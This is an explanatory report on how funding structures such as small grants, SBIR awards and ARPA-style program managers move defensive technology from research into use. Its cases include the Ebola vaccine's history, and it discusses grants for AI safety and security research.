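# Funding structures that turn defensive research into deployed technology quickly

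## What stands between a research result and a defense in use

Defensive technology is technology whose main use is to prevent, detect, block or recover from harm. Examples include a vaccine against an engineered germ, a tool that repairs software flaws, and a monitor that checks an AI model for dangerous behavior. A drug, vaccine, test or device meant for use against a specific attack or outbreak is also called a countermeasure. Governments, charities and companies fund a good deal of research into defensive technology, but promising results often go no further, for reasons that tend to involve money, buyers and contracts as much as science.

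Roughly eight steps lead to a defense in use: the research result, a working prototype, tests under real conditions, approval or certification, production, purchase, installation (for a vaccine, the injection) and upkeep. Different organizations usually pay for different steps, and a project can stall wherever one payer stops before the next starts.

### One vaccine, seventeen years

The Ebola vaccine now sold as Ervebo stalled at several of these points. *From discovery to delivery* (Herder, Graham and Gold, 2020) traces its history through more than 1,600 pages of Canadian government records. In 1999 Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory recruited the virologist Heinz Feldmann, whose team had a vaccine candidate within three years. The scientists had built it as an anti-bioterrorism agent (*Lessons Learned from the Development and Roll-Out of the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP Zaire ebolavirus*).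 The government applied for a patent in July 2002. By 2004 the vaccine had proved 100% effective in animals, but no company wanted it.

In 2006 the laboratory won public funding from a Canadian biosecurity program to make 1,000 to 2,000 doses pure enough for human trials and to work out what regulators would ask for. The budget was Cdn$5.9 million, including contributions in kind. A German contract manufacturer failed twice to produce the material, then delivered 1,350 doses in June 2013 for about Cdn$877,000.

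In May 2010, the Public Health Agency of Canada licensed its Ebola vaccine patent to BioProtection Systems, an Iowa start-up that had never taken a product through approval. The license required the company to make "reasonable efforts" and to report in writing, and shelving the vaccine counted as a fundamental breach. The company sent no report in four years and completed none of the experiments in its own development plan. The agency's laboratory had lost its leading Ebola vaccine scientists by the end of 2010 and was poorly placed to enforce the license.

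In March 2014, Guinea reported dozens of Ebola deaths. Human trials began that October, ten years after the animal results. The start-up and its parent had received $9.7 million from the US government over the six years before the epidemic, and they received $119 million in the three years from 2014. The drug company Merck took over the rights in November 2014, and a large trial in Guinea started the following March. US approval came in late 2019, five years after the first human trials began. *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience for SARS-CoV-2* gives 10 to 15 years as typical. Production still lagged. By November 2018, health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had vaccinated more than 42,000 people with the unapproved product, and Merck reportedly could not yet make it in its industrial plant.

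Herder and colleagues conclude that the private sector was unnecessary here and probably slowed things down. The records support a harsh verdict on BioProtection Systems, but they are weaker evidence that the public laboratory would have been quicker alone. The laboratory had itself considered cancelling the project, and its badly drafted manufacturing contract led to what one document called a "constant stream of negotiations". It is also unclear who would have paid for large human trials before the epidemic. The disagreement is about additionality, the extent to which funding causes something that would not have happened anyway, or not as soon. Additionality is hard to measure because documents record what happened, but not what would have happened without the funding.

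### Readiness levels and the valley of death

The US Department of Defense rates a technology's maturity on a standard scale of nine technology readiness levels, whose definitions appear in the Institute of Medicine's *Technologies to Enable Autonomous Detection for BioWatch* (2013). At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 3, they have shown in the laboratory that the critical function works, and at level 4, the basic components work together on a bench. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a realistic simulation of its setting, and at level 7, it has worked in the setting itself, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. At level 8, the finished system has passed its qualification tests, and at level 9, it has succeeded in real missions.

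The technology readiness scale helps a manager decide whether to keep funding a project, but it measures only the technology. A system can reach level 9 without a factory able to make a million copies, a buyer with a budget or anyone to maintain it. The Institute of Medicine warns that a mature product may be less ready for a particular use than a younger one. For example, COVID-19 antibody treatments worked, but at first they had to be given through a drip. Far more sites could offer them once developers had versions that a nurse could inject into muscle.

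Research funders tend to leave somewhere in the middle of the scale, and buyers tend to arrive near the top. The gap between them is the valley of death, the stage after a promising demonstration when research money has ended and sales have not begun. Costs also jump there. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022) estimates that development from mid-stage human trials to launch typically costs $11.50 for every $1 spent up to the end of the first human trials. The paper came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that pays for late-stage work on countermeasures. At that ratio, a product that took $10 million to get through its first human trials would need about $115 million more to reach launch.

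How hard it is to turn a research result into a defense in use depends partly on whether a government has decided to fund the steps in between. According to *The Convergence of High-Consequence Livestock and Human Pathogen Research and Development*, American funding supports those steps for human drugs, vaccines and tests, but no similar fund exists for animal ones, even though some of the germs infect both people and animals.

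The gap between research and use is different for software. Copying a fix costs almost nothing and most fixes don't need a regulator's approval, so the money and time go into getting thousands of organizations to buy and install them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects the government's slow purchasing of new software to delay the automated rewriting of code in critical infrastructure, however good the tools become.

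The last step from a research result to a defense in use is a transition, in which the research funder hands the technology over to an organization that will buy, run or maintain it. The 2010 Ebola license was formally a transition, but the recipient had neither the money nor the experience to use the rights it received.

### Why defenses stall more often than other products

Many ordinary inventions also fail between research and use, but defenses face extra obstacles. The first is that much of their benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. A person who takes a vaccine also protects the neighbors, and a volunteer who repairs widely used free software protects banks and hospitals that have never heard of it. Since the maker cannot charge these beneficiaries, sales understate what the defense is worth, and private investors put in too little. The Institute for Progress makes the same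 point about AI companies, arguing that they have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but that in the worst case it could be tiny compared with the risk to the public.

Demand is also badly timed. Almost nobody will pay for an Ebola vaccine until there is an epidemic, when everybody wants it at once. The jump from $9.7 million to $119 million shows how sharp the change can be. Johnson and colleagues describe how factories built to make COVID-19 products became hard to keep going after demand fell. They argue that an idle factory is not much use in the next emergency without trained staff, inspected processes and some ongoing production. Each approved product also adds the costs of maintaining its license, manufacturing capability and often a stockpile.

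For many countermeasures, one government may be the only serious customer. No private market exists for a treatment against a germ that a terrorist might release. If the government decides not to buy the product after all, the developer has no one else to sell it to.

A single buyer can also deter investment, because it can push down the price after a firm has paid for development. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends $500 million developing a vaccine, the government wants ten million doses, and each dose costs $5 to make. The firm needs $55 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $500 million, it is better off selling at any price above $5 than not selling, so a buyer without rivals can offer $8. The firm then recovers only $30 million of its development cost. Investors can foresee this, so they don't fund the vaccine.

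Failures raise the break-even price. If one candidate in five succeeds and each costs the same to develop, the winner has to earn back $2.5 billion, which takes a price of $255. A health minister in the middle of an outbreak will see that price as profiteering when a vial costs $5 to fill. Even a well-meaning minister might push it down, and a general assurance of fair treatment will not bind the next minister. Only a commitment that courts will enforce, made before the spending, removes the developer's fear that this will happen. The lack of a price commitment can also hurt the public. The Ebola license did not address the price of any eventual product, although public money had paid for nearly everything up to that point.

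### Push, pull and the contract underneath

One way funders can address these problems is push funding, which pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. A review of the antibiotics business, *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*, lists research grants, tax incentives and public-private partnerships as examples, and finds them especially useful to smaller firms. These firms cannot easily borrow against a product that may never exist. *Mitigating inequitable access to appropriate antibiotics in low- and middle-income countries* explains that push funding lowers the developer's loss when a candidate fails, because the money does not depend on market success.

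Pull funding is money promised in advance and paid only for a result or a delivered product. It costs the funder little if everyone fails, and it rewards whichever approach works, including ones the funder would never have picked. But the developer has to raise money for the work in the meantime and trust that the funder will pay. Many programs combine pull funding with up-front funding through milestone payments, which the funder releases as the developer passes stated technical or regulatory steps.

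The legal form of the deal matters. The U.S. Code gives federal agencies three standard instruments. An agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's own use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support somebody else's work for a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved. It uses a cooperative agreement when it has the same purpose as in a grant but expects to be substantially involved.

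Defensive technology fits awkwardly into funding categories that separate support from purchasing, because an agency that pays for a prototype today may hope to buy a thousand units later. The other transaction agreement, a US government contract form exempt from most standard procurement rules, helps address this problem. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, the military may use it for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, follow-on production. The parties can negotiate commercial-style terms and payment by milestone. The form also lowers some of the barriers, such as special accounting requirements, that keep newcomers from selling to the government. Agencies must still follow the law on spending public money, and they should hold competitions as far as practicable.

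Researchers may wait up to 20 months for an ordinary federal grant, according to the Institute for Progress. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that program managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, can use flexible contracts to get millions of dollars to an investigator practically overnight. Both are extreme cases. Flexible contracts also leave more for the negotiators to get right, and the Canadian laboratory's troubles with its manufacturer show how much delay a poorly drafted agreement can cause.

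### The structures and how to compare them

Seven ways of paying recur in the history of defensive technology.

- With many small grants, a funder spreads its money over a large number of teams and mostly leaves them to get on with the work.
- In a program run by an empowered manager, a temporary official (a program manager at DARPA, a "programme director" at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA) designs the research, picks the teams and may change or stop their work.
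- A prize goes to whoever meets a published goal or wins a contest, and the losers cover their own costs.
- A large milestone-based program carries a few candidates through trials and approval, as BARDA does, and may add at-risk manufacturing, which means building capacity or making product before anyone knows that it works.
- An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, a product that meets a specification and that nobody yet makes at scale.
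- Stockpiles hold finished product in store, while standby capacity means paying factories, contractors or staff to be ready for an emergency.
- Subsidized access gives defenders cheap or free use of powerful AI tools, as in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), where the AI company committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Funding structures can be compared on five measures, each illustrated first with the Ebola vaccine. The most obvious is the time from first funding to first use, which for the vaccine was about nine years, from the Canadian award in 2006 to the Guinea trial in March 2015. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2026 that major weapons programs expect to need more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. Faster is usually better, but the Institute for Progress cautions that some defenses, such as mathematically proving that all critical software is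 secure, were extremely expensive when it wrote and may become cheap as AI improves. For these, it recommends preparing the measurements and purchasing arrangements now and building the defenses later.

Funding structures also differ in who bears the cost of failure. Taxpayers bore nearly all of it for Ebola, although the license was meant to shift development to a company. Who chooses the technology also matters, because officials, scientists and markets make different mistakes. Canada chose an excellent vaccine but a poor partner, and the record contains no sign that any other company submitted a proposal.

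Another factor is whether anyone has committed to buy the defense. Before 2014, nobody had done so for Ebola. The last factor is how fast production can grow once the defense works. Canada had 1,350 doses of an Ebola vaccine just before an epidemic that infected more than 28,000 people. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, vaccine distribution began less than six months after scientists identified the virus's sequence. Johnson and colleagues credit factories and an accepted laboratory measure of protection, both of which existed before the virus appeared.

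AI makes the time to deployment matter more. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the security firm Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a software flaw is minus seven days, meaning that attackers strike, on average, a week before the maker releases a fix. Mandiant does not blame AI for the breaches of 2025, so the figure is better read as a baseline. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published later, at the end of September, found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account by an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. Anthropic, which sells AI models and so has an interest in the urgency, wrote in April that defending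 the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, writes that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have only years for AI. The Institute for Progress calls the interval between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A 20-month wait for a grant could use up that entire interval before the work begins.

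## Many small grants

In a small-grant scheme, a funder publishes a call for proposals, asks experts to score them, and pays modest sums to many of the teams that score well. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, point out that the funder cannot ask for the money back if the project fails, gains no further rights if it succeeds, and never specifies exactly what the researcher must deliver.

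Azoulay and Li argue that these terms make sense when the result would be worth much more to society than its inventor could earn from it and nobody can describe it in advance. One of their examples is a grant titled "concrete computational complexity", which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave to Ronald Rivest, then a young assistant professor. Rivest and two colleagues used the money to develop RSA, an encryption method that secure internet commerce came to depend on. NSF had not foreseen this, so it could hardly have ordered RSA under a contract or offered a prize for it.

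A funder that spreads money over many teams is betting that nobody can pick the winner beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 teams try different approaches and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. To do as well by funding only its favorite, the funder would need the extra money to raise that team's chance from 5% to 64%. The argument weakens once evidence favors one approach, or if all 20 teams share a mistaken assumption.

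### How the American small-business program works

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982, is the largest US grant program for high-tech start-ups. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of it for SBIR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies take part. A smaller related program funds joint work between companies and research institutions. The two programs made more than 6,400 awards in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*.

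A company first competes for a Phase 1 award, which pays it to show that its idea can work. Phase 1 winners may then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop and demonstrate the technology. In Phase 3, the company moves to sales or government use and has to find other money to do so. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) gives the Energy Department's 2019 limits as $200,000 for Phase 1, which should take nine months, and $1.1 million for Phase 2, which runs for two years. The government takes no share in the company.

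At the Energy Department, officials in a technical office, such as the one for solar power, write a topic and invite proposals. Experts from national laboratories, universities and companies review them. The officials rank the applicants on scientific approach, ability to do the work at reasonable cost and likely commercial impact. A separate office handles the awards, and the officials do not know how many applicants will receive one. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards.

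The Air Force relies on scores from three evaluators working independently, whereas a DARPA program manager can choose which proposals to fund. The evaluators score the technology, the team and the commercial potential, and the budget determines the total score a proposal needs. The evaluators ignore the price as long as it is below the maximum, so asking for less money does not help.

Investors and founders told Howell that an application can occupy one or two employees full time for two months. If all 11 applicants in an average competition worked that hard, they would put in 22 to 44 months of labor competing for fewer than two awards. Agencies also have to check applicants for security risks. GAO found that five agencies examined over 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, such as a researcher who was also a professor in China.

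The program also stops if Congress fails to renew it. Its authority ran out on September 30, 2025, while legislators were debating reforms, and agencies paused new awards. The lapse froze billions of dollars, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). President Trump signed a renewal on April 13, 2026, which runs until September 2031. A start-up that was ready for its next award in October 2025 therefore had to go without it for more than six months. Agencies may carry unspent 2026 money into fiscal 2027, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *SBIR/STTR Program Reauthorized Through 2031* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding contracts again by June, according to Host's *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (2026). NASA picked 302 projects in July and August, worth up to $171 million in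 total, according to Jspace News' *NASA's 302 small business picks from July and August* (2026).

### What an award changes

Companies that win grants usually do better afterwards than companies that lose, but this is weak evidence that grants help, because better companies are also more likely to win. To address this, Howell used the Energy Department's rankings of 5,021 applications in 428 competitions from 1995 to 2013. She compared companies just above the award line with companies just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups looked alike beforehand and the budget determined where the line fell, so the award is the most likely cause of any later difference.

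A Phase 1 award of up to $150,000 increased a company's later patents by about 250%, against an average of 12. Howell weighted patents by how often other patents cited them, a rough measure of importance. The award also increased the number of employees by about 19% and revenue by 15%. Howell's earlier paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that an award raised the chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effects were larger for young companies. Each previous SBIR award reduced the effect on patents by 20%.

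A Phase 2 award of up to $1 million roughly doubled a company's citation-weighted patents, against an average of 20, and had no detectable effect on jobs, payroll, revenue or wages. At face value, that is about two citation-weighted patents per $100,000, compared with about 20 for Phase 1. Howell had too few Phase 2 applicants in each competition to compare those just above and below the award line, so she compared all winners with all losers. This probably overstates Phase 2's effect, because the winners may have been better companies to begin with.

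Another possible explanation for the weak Phase 2 results is that the program drove away some of its most promising companies just as they needed larger sums. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, as Howell writes in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, and many of these had raised venture capital. The Phase 2 rules required companies to keep the same business strategy and not to be more than half investor-owned. The weak results are a reason to change the rules for follow-on money, but they don't show that prototypes need less of it.

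Howell also found that an applicant's rank did not predict how well it did later. Reviewers could not rank the plausible proposals, though they may be good at removing hopeless ones. This is probably the best evidence for spreading money widely, because it leaves little reason to give the top applicant ten times as much as the fifth.

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* estimates that for every patent Energy Department grantees produced, other inventors produced three more by building on the work.

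However, Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technologies. A company can obtain patents and hire staff without any power plant or hospital using its product.

### Letting companies choose the problem

A study of the Air Force's SBIR awards comes closer to measuring use. The Air Force traditionally wrote very specific topics, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Open Phase 1 awards were about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for awards on specific topics. The company had to deliver a report on whether its product could work for an Air Force unit interested in buying it.

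*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers near the award cutoff in open and conventional SBIR competitions. The sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. An open award raised the chance of a later military contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, more than two-thirds of the average rate in the sample. It also raised the chances of getting venture capital and a patent. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it seemed to make another SBIR award more likely.

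At $50,000 each, 100 open awards cost $5 million and lead to about 11 extra companies with military contracts, or roughly $440,000 per extra company, not counting any Phase 2 awards. The margin of error around the estimated 11.4-point increase is wide, but the estimate held up in many alternative versions of the analysis.

To check whether open competitions had simply attracted better companies, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to the conventional program before applying to the open one. Among these, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Conventional awards also led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Both results suggest that letting companies choose the problem helps, even when the applicants are similar.

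An important weakness of the study is that it counts any later military contract the company wins, whether or not the contract is for the technology in the grant. For example, the rocket company Aevum won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, before a three-month project would normally have ended. The award may have introduced Aevum to a customer, but it is unlikely to have produced a new rocket. Introducing a start-up to a buyer is still useful, and it may be most of what a $50,000 award can do.

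Open calls probably work better for defenses that can also be sold to civilians. The effect on military contracts was larger among companies outside the aerospace and defense industry, whose products also had civilian customers. A company that sells software for finding security flaws has such customers, but a company with a treatment for a germ that only a terrorist would release does not, and it may not know which germs worry the government.

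Congress required the open model across the Defense Department starting in 2022. The 2026 SBIR renewal addresses companies that depend on one SBIR award after another, which critics call "SBIR mills". Starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October, each agency must limit how many proposals a company can submit. *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the limits as an attempt to fix the problem. The limits should free up reviewers' time, but they don't help a company that has a good prototype and no buyer.

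### The next funder

Small grants are good at producing prototypes, but they usually end at that stage. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $150,000 and 10 lead to a usable prototype. If two of those prototypes find another funder and both succeed, the original funder has spent $7.5 million for each defense that reaches users.

The funder could double the result by making twice as many grants or by doubling the share of prototypes that find a next funder. The table compares the costs of the two options, assuming the second means spending an extra $500,000 per prototype on field tests and finding a buyer. All the figures are invented.

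| | Grants | Prototypes | Find a next funder | Reach users | Cost to the grant-maker | Cost per defense in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| Twice the grants | 200 | 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Twice the follow-on rate | 100 | 10 | 2 in 5 | 4 | $20 million | $5 million |
| Twice the grants, but next funders can afford only two projects | 200 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 | $30 million | $15 million |

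Giving the prototypes further support is cheaper than making more grants as long as it costs less than $1.5 million per prototype. The last row is the most worrying, and it is realistic wherever only one agency could buy the technology. If that agency's budget covers two projects, more grants only lead to more abandoned prototypes. Making more grants is still the better choice when the next funders have too few good prototypes to choose from.

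The 2026 law is meant to improve the follow-on rate. Agencies with large SBIR budgets can now make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to companies that have already had a Phase 2 award. The company must match the award dollar for dollar with new private investment or other government funds. For Defense Department awards, a senior official must also commit to including the technology in the department's budget plans, which directly addresses the lack of a buyer. The matching rule is more doubtful, because a company that can raise $30 million elsewhere may not need the government's help.

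### Quick awards and slow deployment

Small grants can be fast, which is why people often recommend them. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. They offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and promised a decision within 48 hours. An ordinary federal grant can take up to 20 months.

In 2021 the founders published a survey of the scientists they had funded. About 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These figures are high, but they come only from people who got the money, who may overstate its importance out of gratitude and can't know whether another funder would have stepped in a month later. Following the applicants who just missed out, as Howell did, would have given much better evidence. Any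 funder that keeps its applicants' scores can do this at little expense.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes that NSF use its existing fast-grant schemes for research on AI reliability and security. The memo calls an earlier NSF scheme "wildly effective" because more than 10% of its projects had links to transformative results. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how good 10% is.

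If a funder takes a year to decide, the company spends the usual 9 months on Phase 1 and 24 months on Phase 2, and a buyer needs another year to complete a purchase, the whole process takes 57 months. Cutting the decision to two days saves about a fifth of that. Open Air Force awards also shorten the middle part, since Phase 1 lasts three months and Phase 2 lasts 12 to 24. The process is still long for defenses against AI systems whose abilities change within months.

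Quick grants lead to quick deployment when the steps after the research are easy. A Yale team with support from Fast Grants developed SalivaDirect, a coronavirus test that US regulators authorized for emergency use in August 2020. Many laboratories could run it with equipment they already owned, and Yale gave the method away. A new vaccine would have needed large trials and a factory, which a 48-hour grant decision would have done little to speed up.

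### Grants for AI defenses

The case for small grants fits AI safety research fairly well, because nobody knows which methods will work on much more capable models and the benefits would go to everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It offers up to £1 million per project for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them act as people intend. Amazon's cloud business, one of the partners, provides computing credits, which matter because experiments on large models are expensive.

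The next funder for most of this research is an AI company, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A method that works on a small model at a university is of little use until one of these companies tests it on its own systems and builds it into them. A grant-maker can make this more likely by involving the companies from the start.

NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge in 2026. AI companies and more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose its 15 research challenges, which include understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping models under control, and protecting them from deliberate attack. The plan is for universities to lead short, fast-paced projects, with companies contributing computing power and access to models. A nonprofit will run the forum that funds and manages the work, and the organizers will revise the challenges every six months.

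Revising the challenges every six months makes sense in a field that moves this quickly, but a doctoral student needs several years, and a university might hesitate to hire for a challenge that could be dropped at the next revision. AI Forge also chooses the problems centrally, whereas the Air Force study found that companies did better when they chose their own. The comparison is imperfect, because the 15 challenges are much broader than finding a replacement for silver paint. It helps that agencies that might use the results are involved, although this is far from a commitment to buy.

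The Institute for Progress (IFP) pays for project plans through a rolling call for its Launch Sequence, a collection of projects to prepare for advanced AI. Anyone can send in a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If IFP likes it, the author writes an outline and then works with IFP's staff and outside experts on a full plan of under 2,000 words. IFP expects this to take 8 to 14 weeks. Authors receive $10,000 on publication, and people who supply an idea for someone else to write up get $1,000. IFP then introduces authors to philanthropic funders and helps find someone to lead the project. These funders include the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases.

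The process puts most of the effort into the follow-on rate. It also saves applicants time, since a short pitch takes an afternoon and an SBIR application can take two months. But short pitches are also easy to produce in bulk with AI. IFP itself expects AI agents to produce a glut of mediocre grant proposals and is looking for application processes that can handle it. Funders could limit the number of proposals each company submits, but that would also keep out good proposals from companies with several good ideas.

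IFP published 16 proposals in the first round, in 2025, and reports encouraging results. One inspired a billion-dollar NSF program, another led to a philanthropic fund that will buy companies' regulatory documents for drugs, and the Great Refactor won its author grants to explore setting up a nonprofit. These results are mostly new funding and organizations, which is about as much as one could expect so soon. The defense closest to use is probably Simon Grimm's work at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is scaling up a method for detecting unknown germs by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample.

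## Program managers who choose, change and stop projects

In the ARPA model, program managers are in charge of research and, unlike small-grant funders, keep intervening after they pick the teams. The model is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the US government founded in 1958 to avoid further technological surprises after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The Energy Department's version, ARPA-E, received its first funding in 2009. Azoulay and colleagues put DARPA's 2018 research budget at about $3 billion, with roughly 100 program managers, or some $30 million each.

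One analysis breaks the ARPA model into a flexible organization, programs that managers design themselves, managers' discretion in choosing projects, and active management of each project. DARPA keeps its archives largely closed to researchers, so most of the numbers come from ARPA-E.

### Temporary managers and a short chain of command

ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Energy Secretary, so the agency avoids the layers of approval elsewhere in the department. DARPA is similarly independent of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Part of the argument for creating it was that rivalry between the services had let the Soviets reach space first. All of ARPA-E's program directors (its term for program managers) report to one deputy director. DARPA has about ten times the budget but only one more layer of management.

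Both agencies can hire outside the usual civil service rules, which lets them hire quickly and pay more. Managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and stay for three to five years. Since they can't spend a career at the agency, they gain little by building a record of safe choices. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that program directors said the job let them support about 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest technology or venture capital firm. They also said the limited term motivated them.

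A manager's three-year term can end well before the program does. Designing a program takes up to 18 months and its projects then run for up to three years, so the last results can arrive 54 months after the manager starts and 18 months after the manager leaves. Going from a small-business grant to a purchase takes about as long as those 54 months. Among the ARPA-E projects that the committee studied, 70% changed program director at least once. The committee found no sign that the change harmed them, even after allowing for the size and type of project. One reason may be that contractors stay on between directors.

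### A program built around a number

A new program director first looks for "white space", meaning a promising approach that nobody else is funding properly. They then meet researchers and companies, hold workshops, and pitch a program to colleagues. Several former directors told the Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. If the leadership approves the program, the director might get $30 million to divide among ten teams.

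The program usually has a technical target. In 2010 ARPA-E launched GRIDS, a program for storing electricity on the power grid. Applicants could propose novel batteries or other storage concepts, but they had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a drop that would have been large enough to transform the electricity industry. A manager can use a single target to compare a battery with a different way of storing energy, and each team knows what it has to achieve. The $100 figure also became the industry's usual benchmark.

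Defensive programs could use targets of the same kind. One hypothetical target is a system that detects any new germ in a city's sewage within seven days, for less than $1 per resident a year. A manager can do the most damage by choosing the wrong target, because all the teams will then fail, even if they use different methods.

DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that the agency's managers use to test an idea for a program. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised them. The table pairs each question with an answer for BEEST, an ARPA-E program on batteries for electric cars. Most of the answers come from the description of BEEST in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024).

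| Heilmeier's question | Answer for BEEST |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Make a car battery light and cheap enough to sell many more electric cars |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Lithium-ion systems, typically at $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour |
| What is new, and why should it work? | New materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium |
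| Who cares? | Drivers would save money, and the country would import less oil and emit less carbon |
| What are the risks? | Any one approach may fail, so the program backed several |
| How much will it cost? | $35 million, shared by ten teams |
| How long will it take? | About three years for a typical ARPA-E project |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Agreed milestones along the way, then more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at $250 per kilowatt-hour or less |

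The questions are good at exposing vague ideas, but none covers who will buy the result or keep it running. "Who cares?" comes closest, but a manager can answer it by listing people who would benefit, without naming anyone who would pay. Before 2014, a scientist pitching the Ebola vaccine could have answered all eight questions very well without identifying a buyer.

### Choosing against the reviewers' scores

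ARPA-E first asks applicants for a short concept paper, then invites full proposals only from those with the better papers. By the end of 2015 it had received 10,227 concept papers and invited full proposals for about 19% of them. It picked 24% of the 2,335 full proposals. The two-step process spares most rejected applicants the months of work that a small-business application can take.

Outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 and write comments, and applicants may reply. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's head makes the formal decision and nearly always follows the recommendation. DARPA's managers do not have to consult outside reviewers. In the 1960s Robert Taylor, who managed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, gave the contract to a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman rather than to the defense company Raytheon,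 partly because the team seemed a better "cultural fit". The choice worked out well, but it would have been hard to audit.

ARPA-E collects scores on proposals and lets its program directors override them, so researchers can measure how often the directors do. Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each program, they drew a line where funding would have stopped if the scores alone had decided. If a director funded nine proposals, for example, the line fell below the ninth-highest average score. Of the 165 finished projects in the study, 55% had come from below the line. That share would have been zero if directors had followed the scores strictly and about 69% if they had ignored them, so their choices were much closer to ignoring the scores than to following them.

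When two proposals had the same average score, the directors tended to prefer the one with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even if another reviewer was hostile. For example, they tended to prefer scores of 5, 3 and 1 to scores of 3, 3 and 3. They also favored proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even among those with equal averages, although the word appeared in only 2% of reviews. These preferences make sense for an agency that wants a few very large successes, because averaging penalizes ideas that divide experts, and earlier research suggests that reviewers mark down novel proposals.

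The low-ranked projects did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney used three definitions of a low rank and five measures of early results, such as a publication, a patent application or private investment. They found no detectable difference in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In the other two, projects with at least one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to have led to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the results counted. Fifteen comparisons at this significance level would produce one or two such differences by chance.

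However, 165 projects is a small sample. Low-ranked projects were 3 percentage points more likely to attract investment or other commercial interest, but the margin of error runs from about 14 points less likely to 20 points more likely, which is wide given that only 32% of all projects attracted such interest. Many projects were also too recent to show more than early signs. Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, though the data came from the agency itself, which limits how much that could matter.

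A bigger problem is that nobody knows what happened to the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, as Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge. These proposals therefore can't be compared with the low-ranked projects funded in their place. Howell's study of small-business grants did follow rejected applicants, and it found that officials' rankings did not predict success either. Research on medical grants at the National Institutes of Health is more mixed. One study found that projects with worse scores led to fewer citations and patents, but a later analysis of the same grants found that scores predicted results only near the top.

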